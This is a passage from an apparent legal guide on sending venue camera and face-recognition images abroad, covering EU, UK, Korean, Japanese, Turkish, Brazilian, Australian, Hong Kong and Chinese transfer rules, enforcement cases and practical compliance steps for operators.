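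The park next has to find out which authorities could obtain the images, and how. They might get them from the vendor, its cloud company or the telephone network, perhaps without the vendor knowing. Section 702 of the American Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets intelligence agencies require providers of electronic communication services to hand over data about foreigners abroad. A small recognition vendor may or may not count as such a provider, but its cloud company very probably does. The park has to judge whether the authorities' powers go beyond what is necessary and proportionate in a democratic society, and whether visitors have an effective remedy. The power to demand data doesn't rule out a transfer by itself, since European police have it too.

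The answer is currently favourable for the United States. The limits in the 2022 executive order protect all data sent from the EU, whichever route the sender uses. The Board has said that exporters relying on clauses may take the Commission's assessment of those limits into account. The park can therefore record that assessment, add the facts about its own vendor and proceed. It should note that its conclusion depends on the order staying in force.

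### Why encryption doesn't solve the problem

If the destination's law fails the test, the exporter has to either add measures that make up for the shortfall or not send the data. Vendors tend to offer encryption, but it gives less protection in image recognition than in most services.

| Measure | What it prevents | Effect on a recognition service |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypting images on the way | Interception on the network | The server decrypts them on arrival in order to analyse them |
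| Encrypting stored images with the vendor's key | Reading a stolen disk | The vendor holds the key, so an authority can make it use the key |
| Encrypting stored images with a key that only the venue holds | The vendor reading them | Works for backups, but the vendor can't analyse the images |
| Replacing names with codes | Matching a picture to a ticket at a glance | The face still identifies the person |
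| Sending outlines only | Recognising a face | Works for detecting falls, but not for matching faces |
| A promise to resist official demands | Careless handovers | Can't defeat an order that is valid under local law |

In examples attached to its recommendations, the Board found no effective measure where a cloud provider or other processor needs readable data, or where a company abroad has remote access to readable data for business purposes, according to Mondaq's *EDPB Releases Recommendations for Supplementary Measures for Transfers of Personal Data*. The first example fits a recognition server and the second fits a foreign support engineer. Mondaq was writing about the 2020 draft, but the final version kept both examples for cases where the foreign power in question applies in practice.

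Programs can now do some calculations on encrypted data without decrypting it, but they are far slower than ordinary programs, and a live feed from dozens of cameras is one of the harder uses for them. Special processors that shield data even from the cloud company are faster, but the venue must trust the chip maker, which may be subject to the same law as the cloud company. For most venues, the effective measure is still to analyse the images on site.

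### How likely does access have to be?

Most of the argument about these assessments is over whether, if a foreign law would allow agencies to take images of shoppers on an escalator, it matters that no agency is likely to want them.

Businesses that commented on the Board's draft said exporters should be able to consider the likelihood of a request for the data. They argued that the GDPR generally scales duties to risk, and that Schrems II required exporters to consider all the circumstances of a transfer. An article in Lawfare objected that the Board's safeguards would in effect exclude any cloud provider technically able to read the data, which covers much of what the large American providers sell.

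Regulators have been wary of this reasoning. In 2022 the Austrian regulator, ruling on a website that used Google Analytics, held that the GDPR's chapter on transfers contains no risk-based approach, so a contract must give essentially equivalent protection whatever the level of risk. A vendor's letter saying "we have never received a request" is also weak evidence, because a vendor that has received a secret order may be forbidden to mention it.

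The Board's final text took a middle position. DataGuidance's *EDPB adopts final version of recommendations on supplementary measures* (2021) reports that exporters may consider what foreign authorities do in practice and what the recipient has experienced. An exporter may go ahead without extra measures if it has no reason to believe that the problematic law will be applied to its data or its vendor. It must support that conclusion with detailed evidence, including from sources other than the vendor. This test is stricter than showing that access is unlikely.

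The chance that an intelligence agency will seek a venue's images depends on what the vendor holds. A vendor that receives ten-second clips of falls, with blurred faces, and deletes them the next day can make a good case that no agency has ever sought such material. That case is much weaker for a searchable store of face templates from a national stadium, because the store could show who attended a political rally there, and intelligence agencies are known to want to search faces. An operator that relies on a low probability of access should therefore expect that argument to carry less weight the better its system is at identifying people.

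### If the framework fell

The Court annulled the Privacy Shield without a grace period. If it annulled the present framework in the same way, an operator whose vendor relies only on that framework would immediately have no lawful way to transfer its camera images.

Wilson Sonsini's *SCOTUS Ruling Calls Into Question EU-U.S. Personal Data Flows* (2026) recommends that companies consider signing standard contractual clauses now, in addition to relying on the framework. The contract can provide that the clauses take over if the framework ends or the vendor's certification lapses. The operator should keep on file a finished transfer impact assessment and replacement wording for its signs and notices, so that they don't refer to an adequacy decision that no longer exists.

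Whether the clauses would hold depends on why the framework fell. If the Court objected only to the FTC's loss of independence, the limits on surveillance would remain and the theme park's assessment might still support the transfer. The FTC matters less under the clauses because European regulators also supervise the transfer and the recipient accepts their authority. Wilson Sonsini nevertheless advises companies to reconsider assessments that assumed an independent FTC. If the Court instead found the surveillance safeguards or the Review Court inadequate, the clauses would have the same problem, because the same American law would apply. A vendor that needs readable images would have no measure to solve it, and the operator would have to switch the analysis off or move it to Europe and prevent staff abroad from accessing it. An operator that depends on face matching or safety alerts should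 ask before signing whether the vendor can run the system on site, and at what price.

### Consent and the other exceptions

The exceptions in Article 49 let data leave without any continuing protection, so the Board interprets them narrowly and they must not become the rule. The Board treats both regular transfers within a stable relationship between sender and recipient and standing access to a database as systematic. A live camera feed and a support engineer's permanent login fit those descriptions almost exactly.

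The consent exception requires the visitor to agree explicitly to the particular transfer after a warning about its risks. Consent to the face scan alone isn't enough. A valid request must name the operator, the purpose, the kind of data, the recipients or kinds of recipient, and every country involved. It must also state that consent is the ground for the transfer, that the visitor can withdraw it, that the Commission hasn't found the country's data protection adequate, and that there may be no regulator or enforceable rights there. This information could fit on a booth's screen, but visitors won't read it while walking through a turnstile.

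For continuous cameras, three features of consent cause trouble in practice:

- **Each person decides.** If 30,000 people enter a stadium and 99 per cent agree, 300 have refused, and the feed sends their images abroad with everyone else's.
- **It covers only the transfer described.** If the vendor adds a subcontractor in another country, the operator has to ask everyone again, including day visitors whose names it never knew.
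- **It can end at any time.** After a withdrawal, the operator has to leave one person out of the feed, as it would after an objection to filming.

Public authorities can't use this exception when exercising their public powers. Selling swimming tickets probably doesn't count as exercising them. But a city that justifies its pool cameras by pointing to a public task will find it awkward to argue that it isn't exercising public powers.

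Consent works best for an AI photo attraction, where one willing person looks at a screen before the machine takes one picture. The GDPR doesn't expressly limit the consent exception to occasional transfers, so an operator can argue that it covers a booth that runs all day. The Board's warning about exceptions becoming the rule weakens that argument, and relying on consent gives visitors less protection than any other route. Standard clauses with the booth's vendor cost little and avoid the dispute.

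Other exceptions can cover single events at a venue, but not its ordinary operation.

| Exception | Where it could help a venue | Why it doesn't cover the cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Contract with the visitor | Sending one guest's photograph to a hotel abroad that the guest booked through the venue | The transfer must be occasional and necessary to the contract |
| Legal claims | Sending footage of an accident to a court abroad where an injured tourist is suing | It needs a specific procedure, and the possibility of a future claim isn't enough |
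| Vital interests | Sending images of an unconscious swimmer to a doctor abroad who is needed to treat them | It applies only to people who can't consent, and most swimmers can |
| Compelling legitimate interests | A rare transfer for which no other route works | It can't be repetitive, may concern only a few people and must be reported to the regulator |

At most, the vital-interests exception covers the images a pool sends once somebody is in danger. Pool operators may want to rely on it more broadly because their cameras exist to save lives, but the system sends images of every swimmer all day to find anyone in difficulty.

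### What Meta and the Commission had to pay

In May 2023 the Irish regulator imposed the largest fine for unlawful transfers, €1.2 billion, on Meta's Irish company for continuing to send Facebook users' data to the United States after Schrems II. Meta had used standard contractual clauses and added its own protective measures, but the regulator found that these didn't make up for the weaknesses the Court had identified in American law. It also rejected the Article 49 exceptions, including consent, for transfers that were systematic and continuous. The regulator had not planned to impose a fine, but its counterparts in other countries objected, and the Board's binding decision required one. Meta said it would appeal.

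No museum will receive a fine of that size, because the GDPR caps fines for these breaches at €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The orders that came with the fine are more relevant to a venue. The regulator gave Meta five months to suspend transfers and six months to stop unlawfully processing, including storing, the data it had already sent to the United States. The new framework came into force that July, before either deadline, so Meta did not have to comply. A stadium under a similar order would lose its gate system mid-season unless it had an alternative. It would also have to recover or delete images held by a vendor that might already have used them for training.

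In the other case, Thomas Bindl, a German who founded a company that pursues data-protection claims, used a European Commission website to register for an event in March 2022. He clicked the site's "Sign in with Facebook" link, which sent his IP address, which identifies an internet connection, to Meta in the United States. There was no adequacy decision for the country at the time, and the Commission had no clauses in place. In January 2025 the EU's General Court ordered the Commission to pay Bindl €400. Wery (2025), in *L’arroseur arrosé*, points out the irony that the institution behind the rules had broken them.

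Bindl lost on his other transfer claims. One concerned a connection through Amazon's network to a server in Munich, under a contract with Amazon's Luxembourg company. The court found no transfer there, and held that the mere risk of American authorities demanding data from an American-owned provider wasn't one. This supports the Board's view of local data centres with foreign owners. For another connection, Bindl's own settings had made him appear to be in the United States, so the Commission wasn't responsible for the routing.

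The ruling also bears on museum apps whose built-in code sends a visitor's photograph straight to a vendor. The court held that the Commission had created the conditions for the transfer by putting the link on its page, even though it never held the IP address and passed it on itself. A museum that embeds a vendor's code is doing much the same, so it would be unwise to argue that the visitor was the exporter.

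If 5,000 users of a photo booth were each awarded €400, the total would be €2 million. This is closer to an upper limit than a forecast, because the Court of Justice requires each claimant to show some damage beyond the breach itself. But the General Court accepted that Bindl's uncertainty about what was happening to his IP address was damage, and a visitor could make the same argument more strongly about a photograph of their face. Regulators can act against large, continuous transfers, as Meta's case shows, but Bindl's case shows that an individual can bring a claim without a regulator, over a single connection that the operator can't justify.

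### The British test

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's three routes after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed the standard for the first two from February 2026. Protection in the receiving country must now be "not materially lower" than in the UK, whereas EU law requires it to be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's own. Ministers apply the British test when they approve a country, and the exporter applies it when it relies on a contract.

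| | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Essentially equivalent protection | Protection not materially lower |
| Approved countries | The Commission decides | The Secretary of State decides |
| Authority in the destination | The GDPR refers to an independent one | The Act refers to the existence and powers of one |
| Usual contract | Standard contractual clauses | The International Data Transfer Agreement, or a British addendum to the EU clauses |
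| Exporter's own check | A transfer impact assessment that follows the Board's recommendations | A reasonable and proportionate judgment that the test is met |
| Certified American vendors | Covered by the framework | Covered only if they have also joined its UK extension |

The EU and UK rules differ most in the check that the exporter must make. A British operator must act "reasonably and proportionately", which under the Act depends on the circumstances, including the nature and volume of the data. This gives British operators much of the risk-based approach that businesses sought from the Board. A small museum that occasionally sends a blurred clip to a vendor abroad can do a short assessment, but a football club that sends 40,000 faces every match day needs a longer one because it sends a lot of sensitive data. The courts haven't yet settled how far "not materially lower" falls below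 "essentially equivalent", so an operator with sites in both London and Dublin will find it simpler to meet the EU standard at both.

The wording on regulators also makes *Slaughter* less of a threat in the United Kingdom, because a minister could accept that the FTC exists and has adequate powers without having to find it independent. Britain's approval of the framework would not lapse automatically if the Court of Justice annulled the Commission's decision. In practice, however, it depends on the American scheme, which vendors might leave if it no longer gave them access to the EU market. Under British guidance, senders should also identify biometric data as sensitive when they use the extension.

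Consent also remains only an exception in the United Kingdom, so a British venue with a live feed would have the same problem with people who refuse.

The looser British test can also affect venues in the EU. The Commission renewed its adequacy decision for the United Kingdom in December 2025, for six years, so a theatre in Dublin can send images to a vendor in London without standard contractual clauses. If that vendor lets engineers in India view the images, the British test applies to that transfer. The theatre's contract should therefore name the countries where the vendor may send images and require the theatre's agreement before the vendor adds another.

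## Sending images out of countries that rely more on consent

In South Korea, Japan, Brazil and Australia, a visitor's consent can justify regular transfers abroad, which it can rarely do in the EU or the United Kingdom. A photo booth operator can rely on this, but operators of continuous cameras need a legal route that doesn't depend on consent, even in these countries. Türkiye relied heavily on consent until 2024, and Hong Kong passed a strict transfer rule in the 1990s but has never brought it into force.

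### South Korea's five routes

Article 28-8 of South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act, which Prighter's *Cross-Border Transfer of Personal Information* reproduces in English, bans transfers by default. It allows them in five cases:

1. The person has given separate consent to the transfer.
2. A Korean law or a treaty provides for it.
3. The operator needs to outsource processing or storage in order to conclude or perform a contract with the person, and has disclosed the details in its privacy policy or told the person directly, for example by email.
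4. The recipient holds a certification that the regulator accepts, and protects the data accordingly.
5. The regulator has recognised the destination's protection as substantially equal to Korea's.

Under the act, transferring data includes giving it to someone abroad, letting them view it, having them process it, and storing it abroad. The act's text therefore covers an engineer abroad who opens a frame on a server in Seoul. In the EU, the same conclusion comes from the European Data Protection Board's guidelines.

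The fifth route is still narrow. The Korean chapter of Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026) reports that the regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), recognised the EU as its first destination in September 2025. It planned to assess the United Kingdom and Japan, and to create a separate mechanism for the United States. Standard contractual clauses were also only planned as of March 2026, so a Korean theme park could not have sent images to Texas on the strength of a contract alone, as a Portuguese park could.

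Under the Korean act, an operator that relies on consent has to tell people five things before they agree. If a photo booth at an aquarium in Busan sends pictures to an AI model in Singapore, its screen has to show (1) that the photograph will be sent, (2) that it will go to Singapore over the internet when the customer presses the button, (3) the name and contact details of the company receiving it, (4) what the company will use it for and how long it will keep it, and (5) how to refuse and what happens then, which in this case is that the customer gets no souvenir. If any of these details changes, the operator has to inform people and ask again. The EU's list is similar, but it accepts a description of the kind of recipient instead of a name.

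In Korea, a face template that identifies someone is sensitive information and normally needs its own consent. A stadium that uses a foreign vendor to enrol fans for face entry may therefore have to ask for consent twice, once for the template and once for sending data abroad. For a child under 14, a legal guardian has to consent.

### Outsourcing and people without a contract

The third route is the most useful for venues, but it covers only outsourcing. According to Chambers, a company outsources when the recipient handles the data for the sender's purpose and benefit. If the recipient handles it for its own, the sender is providing the data to a third party, which normally needs consent or another legal basis. Outsourcing needs a written contract and disclosure, and the contract with a foreign recipient must also cover security and complaint handling.

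It is less clear whether this route covers people who have no contract with the venue. Korean law lets operators run fixed cameras in places open to the public, for purposes such as safety and crime prevention, without consent if they post a sign. The act exempts those cameras from its usual rules on consent to collection, but not from Article 28-8. A season-ticket holder has a contract with the club, and a swimmer who bought a ticket has one with the pool. Someone who just walks through a shopping mall has no contract with it, so the mall can't easily say that it outsources the analysis of that person's image to perform one. A mall that doesn't want to depend on a generous reading of the law should analyse the images on site, or choose a vendor that has the certification or is in the EU.

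### What the Korean cases turned on

The Korean transfer cases below involved a payment app, an online marketplace, a cryptocurrency exchange and a video app, not cameras in a venue. These businesses all had registered users whom they could have asked or notified. The cases show what the regulator expects of notices and recipients, but not how it would treat sending abroad images of people who were merely filmed.

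The largest case concerned Kakao Pay, a Korean payment service that customers can use in Apple's App Store. According to the regulator (PIPC, 2025), Kakao Pay sent data to Alipay's Singapore company, which scored customers for Apple on how likely they were to have enough money for a purchase. In 2018 Kakao Pay sent the data of about 16 million users in three batches so that Alipay could build the scoring model. From June 2019 to May 2024 it sent data every day, eventually covering about 40 million people. Fewer than 20 per cent of its users had registered Kakao Pay with Apple, and the data included Android users, who had no use for the score.

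In January 2025 the regulator found a different fault in each company:

- Kakao Pay had provided the data to a third party without consent. Its penalty was 5.968 billion won, according to Asia Business Daily's *Unauthorized Overseas Transfer of 'Personal Information'*, or about 150 won per user.
- Apple had outsourced work to Alipay without telling users. Its privacy policy named another overseas contractor but not this one. Apple had to pay 2.405 billion won, plus a small fine.
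- Alipay had built its model from data that Kakao Pay had sent unlawfully. The regulator ordered it to destroy the model.

Kakao Pay sued, arguing that it had only outsourced processing, which needs no consent. The Seoul Administrative Court upheld the penalty on 11 June 2026 (이데일리, *알리페이에 고객정보 유출…法 "카카오페이, 60억 과징금 정당*, 2026). According to the Korean technology newspaper 전자신문 (*카카오페이 판결 후폭풍*, 2026), the court held that Kakao Pay had provided the data to Alipay rather than outsourced its processing. It also treated the 24 encrypted items Kakao Pay sent and the scores Alipay calculated from them as substantially the same information. Kakao Pay appealed on 24 June, still maintaining that this was outsourcing (손, *카카오페이 "알리페이 제공은 업무 위탁"…과징금 59억 판결에 항소*, 2026).

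A venue could make the same mistake. Suppose a concert hall sends pictures of everyone at its gates to a foreign vendor that works for a ticketing company, and the vendor scores each visitor for the risk of ticket resale. The hall would have trouble calling this outsourcing, because the score serves the ticketing company. If only a fifth of the audience bought tickets through that company, the hall would also be sending pictures of the other four-fifths abroad for no reason, as Kakao Pay did with its Android users' data. Given the court's view of the scores in that case, the vendor would find it hard to argue that it keeps only numbers.

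The order against Alipay matters most to vendors that train models on customers' images, because it applies to past training, which a customer's opt-out doesn't affect. In an analysis published by IAPP, the lawyer Kyoungsic Min contrasts the order with European practice, where regulators have mostly targeted the underlying data. If a vendor had to destroy a recognition model, every venue using it would lose the service, including venues whose own images were lawful.

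Temu, a Chinese shopping platform, was penalised in May 2025 for not telling users that it outsourced the processing or storage of their data to companies in China, Singapore, Japan and elsewhere. It had not disclosed this in its privacy policy or notified users, and it had not supervised the companies. Asia Business Daily's *Unauthorized Collection of Korean Sellers' ID Cards and Facial Videos* reports a penalty of 1.369 billion won and a fine of 17.6 million won. Much of the outsourced work was for deliveries, according to The Korea Times (2025). A shop generally has to pass on an address to get a parcel delivered, so disclosure would probably have made those transfers lawful.

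Temu had also collected identity cards and facial videos from Korean sellers to verify them. The regulator objected to the collection of this material, not to sending faces abroad, as headlines mentioning the videos could suggest. Temu destroyed the material during the investigation. This part of the case can inform a venue's legal basis for checking faces at enrolment, but not its transfers.

Consent can fail even when a company asks for it, as it did at Bithumb, a cryptocurrency exchange. Between September and November 2025, Bithumb shared its order book, the list of customers' offers to buy and sell, with a foreign exchange. 장 (2026), in *개보위, 빗썸에 과징금 2.1억*, reports that users had agreed to a transfer to an exchange called Stellar, but their member numbers and orders went to another exchange's system at bingx.com. Bithumb had also sent names, wallet addresses and dates of birth to 13 foreign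 exchanges without separate consent when customers moved assets there. In June 2026 the regulator imposed a penalty of 210 million won and ordered Bithumb to make its transfers lawful.

The Busan photo booth could easily end up in the same position. If its vendor switches to a cheaper AI model run by another company, customers will be agreeing to the wrong recipient until the screen is updated. The operator's contract should forbid the vendor from changing the recipient before then.

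The regulator accepted that anti-money-laundering rules gave Bithumb a reason to send details of senders and recipients, but held that the transfer still had to meet the act's conditions. By the same reasoning, a pool's duty to keep swimmers safe wouldn't excuse it from finding a legal route for sending its images abroad. Financial News' *The Special Financial Information Act Is Not Enough* (2026) quotes an official at another exchange who points out that even a member number can be personal data when combined with other information. The number a tracking system gives a swimmer can also be personal data if the pool can match it to a recording.

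TikTok's penalty in July 2026 was much larger, at 10.306 billion won according to 이 (2026), in *개인정보위, 틱톡·애플에 105억 과징금 부과…'정보주체 동의' 의무 강화*, but most of the case was about data collected for advertising. The Korea Times' *TikTok fined $7 mil. for unlawful collection of user data for ads* (2026) describes how TikTok collected data on what 9.45 million Korean users did on other companies' websites and apps, and used it for advertising. The transfer fault concerned TikTok Lite, a version of the app that lets users exchange points for cash. According to Financial News' *Targeted Ads Hidden Behind “Mandatory Consent” Lead to 10.558 Billion Won* (2026), TikTok sent the data of people who cashed in their points to affiliates abroad without disclosing which data it sent, why, or how long the affiliates would keep it. The penalty is therefore a poor guide to what a transfer fault alone would cost.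 On 9 November, TikTok sued to overturn the decision, as 홍 (2026), in *[단독] 틱톡, 103억 과징금 불복 소송 제기*, reports.

In that decision the regulator also stressed that the transfer rules cover providing, storing or processing data through foreign companies or affiliates, as well as physically moving it abroad. A theme park in Korea that sends camera images to its foreign parent company has to treat the parent as a recipient and disclose the same details.

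DeepSeek is a closer precedent for museum apps. The Chinese chatbot left South Korea's app stores in February 2025 after investigators found that it was sending data to ByteDance's servers. IAPP reports that in April the regulator ordered DeepSeek to stop unlawful transfers and delete the data it had already exported. A museum app that sends visitors' photographs and questions to a model abroad handles similar data.

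### Korean penalties since September 2026

The regulator can impose a penalty of up to 3 per cent of a company's total turnover, excluding any turnover the company proves is unrelated to the violation. An amendment, which the law firm Hwawoo dates to 11 September 2026, raises the ceiling to 10 per cent in certain cases. These include an intentional or grossly negligent violation that affects more than ten million people, and a second violation of the same type within three years if both were intentional or grossly negligent. A single pool won't reach ten million people, but a vendor that analyses images for a national chain of malls might. The regulator can also order a company to suspend transfers, which would stop a cloud-based gate immediately.

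Venues that use face recognition have more reason to expect an inspection than they did a year ago. 南方都市报's *中国企业出海韩国第一关* (2026) reports that the regulator's 2026 inspection plan moved from reacting to incidents towards checking risky sectors in advance, and that the plan lists biometric data among six priorities.

### Japan

Japan's Act on the Protection of Personal Information requires a person's consent before a company provides their personal data to a third party in a foreign country. The company must first tell them the country's name, what protection its law offers and what the recipient does to protect the data. Within Japan, a company can pass data to a contractor without consent. That exception doesn't automatically extend to contractors abroad, so a venue in Osaka may need visitors' consent to send their images to a vendor in California, but not to one in Tokyo.

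A venue in Japan can send images abroad without consent if the recipient is in a country whose data protection Japan recognises, which covers the European Economic Area and the United Kingdom. It can also do so if the recipient has a system that meets Japanese standards, usually because a contract or group rules require it or because the recipient is certified under the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum's cross-border privacy scheme. In the second case, the venue must check regularly that the recipient keeps to those standards and give visitors information about this on request. For continuous cameras, a contract requiring the recipient to meet Japanese standards is the realistic choice.

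The act also allows a transfer without consent where it is necessary to protect someone's life, body or property and consent is difficult to obtain. This is broader than the EU's exception for vital interests, which applies only if the swimmer is incapable of consenting. Neither exception suits a feed that runs all day.

The regulator doesn't count some cloud storage as providing data. If the contract says that the cloud company won't handle the personal data, and access controls prevent it from doing so, the customer needs neither consent nor an outsourcing arrangement. Its security measures must still take account of the foreign country's law. An image-recognition vendor will rarely qualify, because its job is to analyse the images. Even a host that only stores them may not qualify. In March 2024 the regulator concluded that a payroll-software company that called itself a cloud provider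 did handle customers' data, partly because its terms allowed this and because its maintenance accounts could open the data. A vendor with a support login to a venue's recordings would have the same problem.

A gap in Japan's transfer rule could matter more to venues than any of the rule's exceptions. The rule covers only "personal data", which the act defines as personal information in a database organised so that people can be looked up. According to the regulator's published answers, recordings that staff can search only by date and time are not such a database. A raw video feed may therefore fall outside the transfer rule, although the venue must still meet the act's other duties, such as stating its purpose. The rule does cover a list of members' face templates. An operator shouldn't rely on the gap if a foreign vendor turns the feed into a searchable list of faces for it, because the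 operator would then have a database, even though it is kept abroad.

The reform plan that the regulator published in January 2026 included specific rules for face data. Companies using face templates would have to publicise certain facts about how they handle them. It would be easier for people to demand that a company stop using their templates, and companies could no longer pass templates to third parties merely by offering an opt-out. The plan also proposed financial penalties, which the act has lacked, for some serious violations. An operator planning a face gate in Japan should check which of these proposals have become law and when they take effect, because a system that can't find and remove one person's template would need rebuilding.

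### Türkiye

For years most Turkish companies sent data abroad on the basis of explicit consent. The regulator had never published a list of countries with adequate data protection, and the alternative, a written undertaking that the regulator had to approve, was slow. An amendment to Article 9 of the data-protection law took effect on 1 June 2024 and let companies use the old consent route only until 1 September 2024.

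Turkey's new rule resembles the EU's. A transfer needs an adequacy decision or a safeguard, such as a standard contract, group rules or an approved undertaking. Explicit consent, given after a warning about the risks, is still allowed as a basis, but only for occasional transfers. The Turkish text expressly limits the exception to transfers that aren't repetitive, which excludes a live camera feed or a photo booth that runs every day. This is stricter than the GDPR, which doesn't expressly set that limit for consent.

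Most venues will therefore use the standard contract, which the parties can't alter. According to the Turkish chapter of Chambers, the parties must notify the regulator within five business days of signing it. Missing that deadline can cost between 90,308 and 1,806,177 lira in 2026, and the regulator can fine the vendor as well as the venue. An unlawful transfer can cost between 256,357 and 17,092,242 lira. An EU operator keeps its signed clauses on file until a regulator asks for them, so a European chain opening a site in Istanbul could easily miss the Turkish deadline.

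The contract covers only the export, so signing one wouldn't have made the Turkish gyms' palm scans lawful.

### Brazil

Brazil's data-protection law allows images to be sent abroad if the person consents specifically to the transfer. The person must first be told that the transfer is international, and the request must stand out from requests about other purposes. Other grounds include recognition of the destination's data protection, standard clauses, group rules, a legal obligation and a contract with the person. Legitimate interests, which a mall might rely on to film its shoppers, is not a ground for transfer. In January 2026 Brazil and the EU recognised each other's data protection, so a museum in São Paulo can send images to a vendor in Germany without standard clauses.

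Brazil's regulator, the ANPD, issued standard clauses for other destinations in August 2024 and gave companies a year to adopt them. The parties must use the clauses unchanged, and the exporter must publish a page in plain Portuguese that explains the transfer, including its purpose and the destination country. Under the same resolution, it isn't an international transfer when a foreign company collects data directly from a person, which is similar to the EU's example of Maria and the clothing shop.

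Consent works especially badly in Brazilian football. Since June 2025 the country's general sports law has required arenas with more than 20,000 places to identify spectators biometrically at the entrance. A fan who refuses can't attend the match, so a club can't treat the fan's agreement as freely given. The legal obligation gives the club a basis for the scan, but it doesn't easily cover sending the data abroad, because the law doesn't require the identification to happen on a foreign server. A club with a foreign vendor should use the standard contractual clauses or keep the biometric templates in Brazil.

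The regulator can fine a company up to 2 per cent of its turnover in Brazil, capped at 50 million reais for each infringement. It can also order the company to delete the data or stop using it.

### Australia

Australian law doesn't ban transfers by default. Before disclosing personal information to an overseas recipient, an operator must take reasonable steps to ensure that the recipient doesn't breach the Australian Privacy Principles, the core rules of the Privacy Act. The operator usually remains liable for what the recipient does, so if a vendor in Manila leaks a stadium's face templates, the law generally treats the leak as the stadium's own breach. In practice, the operator needs a contract with the vendor and a reason to believe that the vendor will comply with it.

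Consent removes this liability. The operator has to tell visitors expressly that, if they agree, it won't be responsible for ensuring that the recipient follows the Australian rules. This gives visitors a good reason to refuse, and their consent is hardly informed if they don't understand it. An operator with a decent vendor gains little by asking. The operator can also avoid the duty if it reasonably believes that the recipient is subject to a law or binding scheme that gives people substantially similar protection that they can enforce. Since a 2024 amendment, the government can approve countries for this purpose.

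The rule applies only to a "disclosure". The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) accepts that storing data with a foreign cloud company may be the operator's own "use" rather than a disclosure, if the contract limits the company to storage and access and the operator keeps effective control. A vendor that analyses faces does more than store them, so an operator that sends it images should assume it is making a disclosure. Either way, the operator must state in its privacy policy whether it is likely to disclose information overseas and, where practicable, in which countries. Bunnings avoided these questions by matching faces on a server in each shop.

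For a serious breach, a court can impose the greatest of A$50 million, three times the benefit gained, or 30 per cent of the company's adjusted turnover during the breach.

### Hong Kong

Section 33 of Hong Kong's Personal Data (Privacy) Ordinance would allow transfers out of the territory only under certain conditions, such as written consent, a destination with similar law, or reasonable precautions by the sender. Legislators passed it in 1995, but the government has never brought it into force. Using a server abroad therefore doesn't by itself require an operator in Hong Kong to get consent or have any particular document.

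The regulator nevertheless regards the upload as a cross-border transfer. Its model framework for AI and personal data takes this view of any organisation that uploads personal data to an AI model on servers outside Hong Kong, according to *中港兩地加碼收緊 AI 監管* (2026), an article on the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞. The article presents the framework as new, but the regulator first published it in June 2024. The framework is guidance and creates no offence.

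The label still has consequences, because the ordinance's general principles apply to the data wherever it goes. An operator has to tell visitors why it is collecting their data and what kinds of organisation may receive it, and it needs consent to use the data for a new purpose. It has to make sure, by contract or otherwise, that a processor in Hong Kong or abroad keeps the data secure and doesn't hold it longer than necessary. The regulator used principles like these in 2024 against the iris-scanning service World, whose case has its own section. Under the framework, removing names and telephone numbers isn't enough to make data anonymous.

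The regulator can't fine a company directly for breaking the principles. It issues an enforcement notice, and ignoring the notice is a crime that carries a fine of up to HK$50,000 and two years in prison on a first conviction.

### The six countries compared

| Country | Default rule | Routes without consent | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | No transfer unless one of five routes applies | Disclosed outsourcing needed for a contract with the person; a certified recipient; a recognised destination, so far the EU; a law or treaty | Up to 3% of turnover, or 10% in aggravated cases; orders to suspend transfers |
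| Japan | Consent before a third party abroad receives personal data | A recipient in the European Economic Area or the UK; a recipient held to Japanese standards; protection of life, body or property | Up to ¥100 million for a company that defies an order |
| Türkiye | No regular transfer without an adequacy decision or a safeguard | A standard contract, notified within five business days; group rules; an approved undertaking | Up to about 17.1 million lira; up to about 1.8 million lira for not notifying the contract |
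| Brazil | No transfer without a listed ground, of which specific consent is one | Standard clauses; group rules; a recognised destination, such as the EU; a legal obligation or a contract | Up to 2% of Brazilian turnover, capped at 50 million reais per infringement |
| Australia | Transfer allowed, but the operator must take reasonable steps and usually answers for the recipient | The default itself; a recipient under a similar, enforceable law | For serious breaches, the greatest of A$50 million, three times the benefit or 30% of turnover |
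| Hong Kong | No transfer rule in force, only general principles | None needed, but the operator must control its processors | Up to HK$50,000 and two years in prison for ignoring an enforcement notice |

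## Where consent is not enough to send images abroad

Some laws restrict where images may go even if every visitor in the picture has agreed. China, Russia and Türkiye keep certain data in the country or let it leave only through an official procedure, and the United States restricts six countries' access to large collections of biometric data. These laws protect the state's security, or its control over data, as well as the visitor's privacy, so the visitor can't waive them. They can rule out a vendor, so it makes sense for an operator to check them before drafting a consent form.

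### China's official routes

A venue in China that wants to send visitors' personal information abroad generally needs their separate consent and an official route for the transfer. IAPP's *A case study in China privacy operations* lists three routes: a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China, a certification, and a standard contract with the foreign recipient. The venue files the contract with the regulator's local branch. The certification rules took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Mondaq's *Alarm bells for multinationals on data compliance*.

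The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-border Data Flows* relaxed the system in March 2024. The route now depends on how many people's data the company has sent abroad since 1 January of the current year.

| Data sent abroad since 1 January | Official route |
|---|---|
| Ordinary personal information of fewer than 100,000 people | None |
| Ordinary personal information of 100,000 to 1 million people | Standard contract or certification |
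| Ordinary personal information of 1 million people or more | Security assessment |
| Sensitive personal information of fewer than 10,000 people | Standard contract or certification |
| Sensitive personal information of 10,000 people or more | Security assessment |

Operators of critical infrastructure need an assessment regardless of volume. Chinese law treats face templates and all personal information about children under 14 as sensitive, and no volume of sensitive information is exempt. Suppose a theme park in Guangzhou sends templates to a vendor in Singapore, and 3,000 new people use its face gate each day. The park needs a contract or certification from the first visitor on 1 January, and on 4 January it passes 10,000 people, the threshold for an assessment. In practice, it has to obtain the assessment, which is valid for three years, before it opens the gate.

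The 2024 rules also exempt some exports from all three routes. One exemption covers data that a company must send abroad to perform a contract with the person, such as a hotel booking. The park would struggle to use it for the face gate, since a gate can compare faces on site. Another covers emergencies that threaten someone's life, health or property but, like its EU counterpart, it wouldn't cover a pool's permanent feed. Under either exemption, the exporter still has other duties, including informing people, obtaining separate consent where the law requires it and assessing the impact on them.

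Chinese vendors with foreign customers have a separate exemption. If a shopping mall in Bangkok sends images to Hangzhou for analysis, the vendor can return the results without using one of China's official transfer routes, as long as it adds no personal information or important data from China. The mall still has to comply with Thai law.

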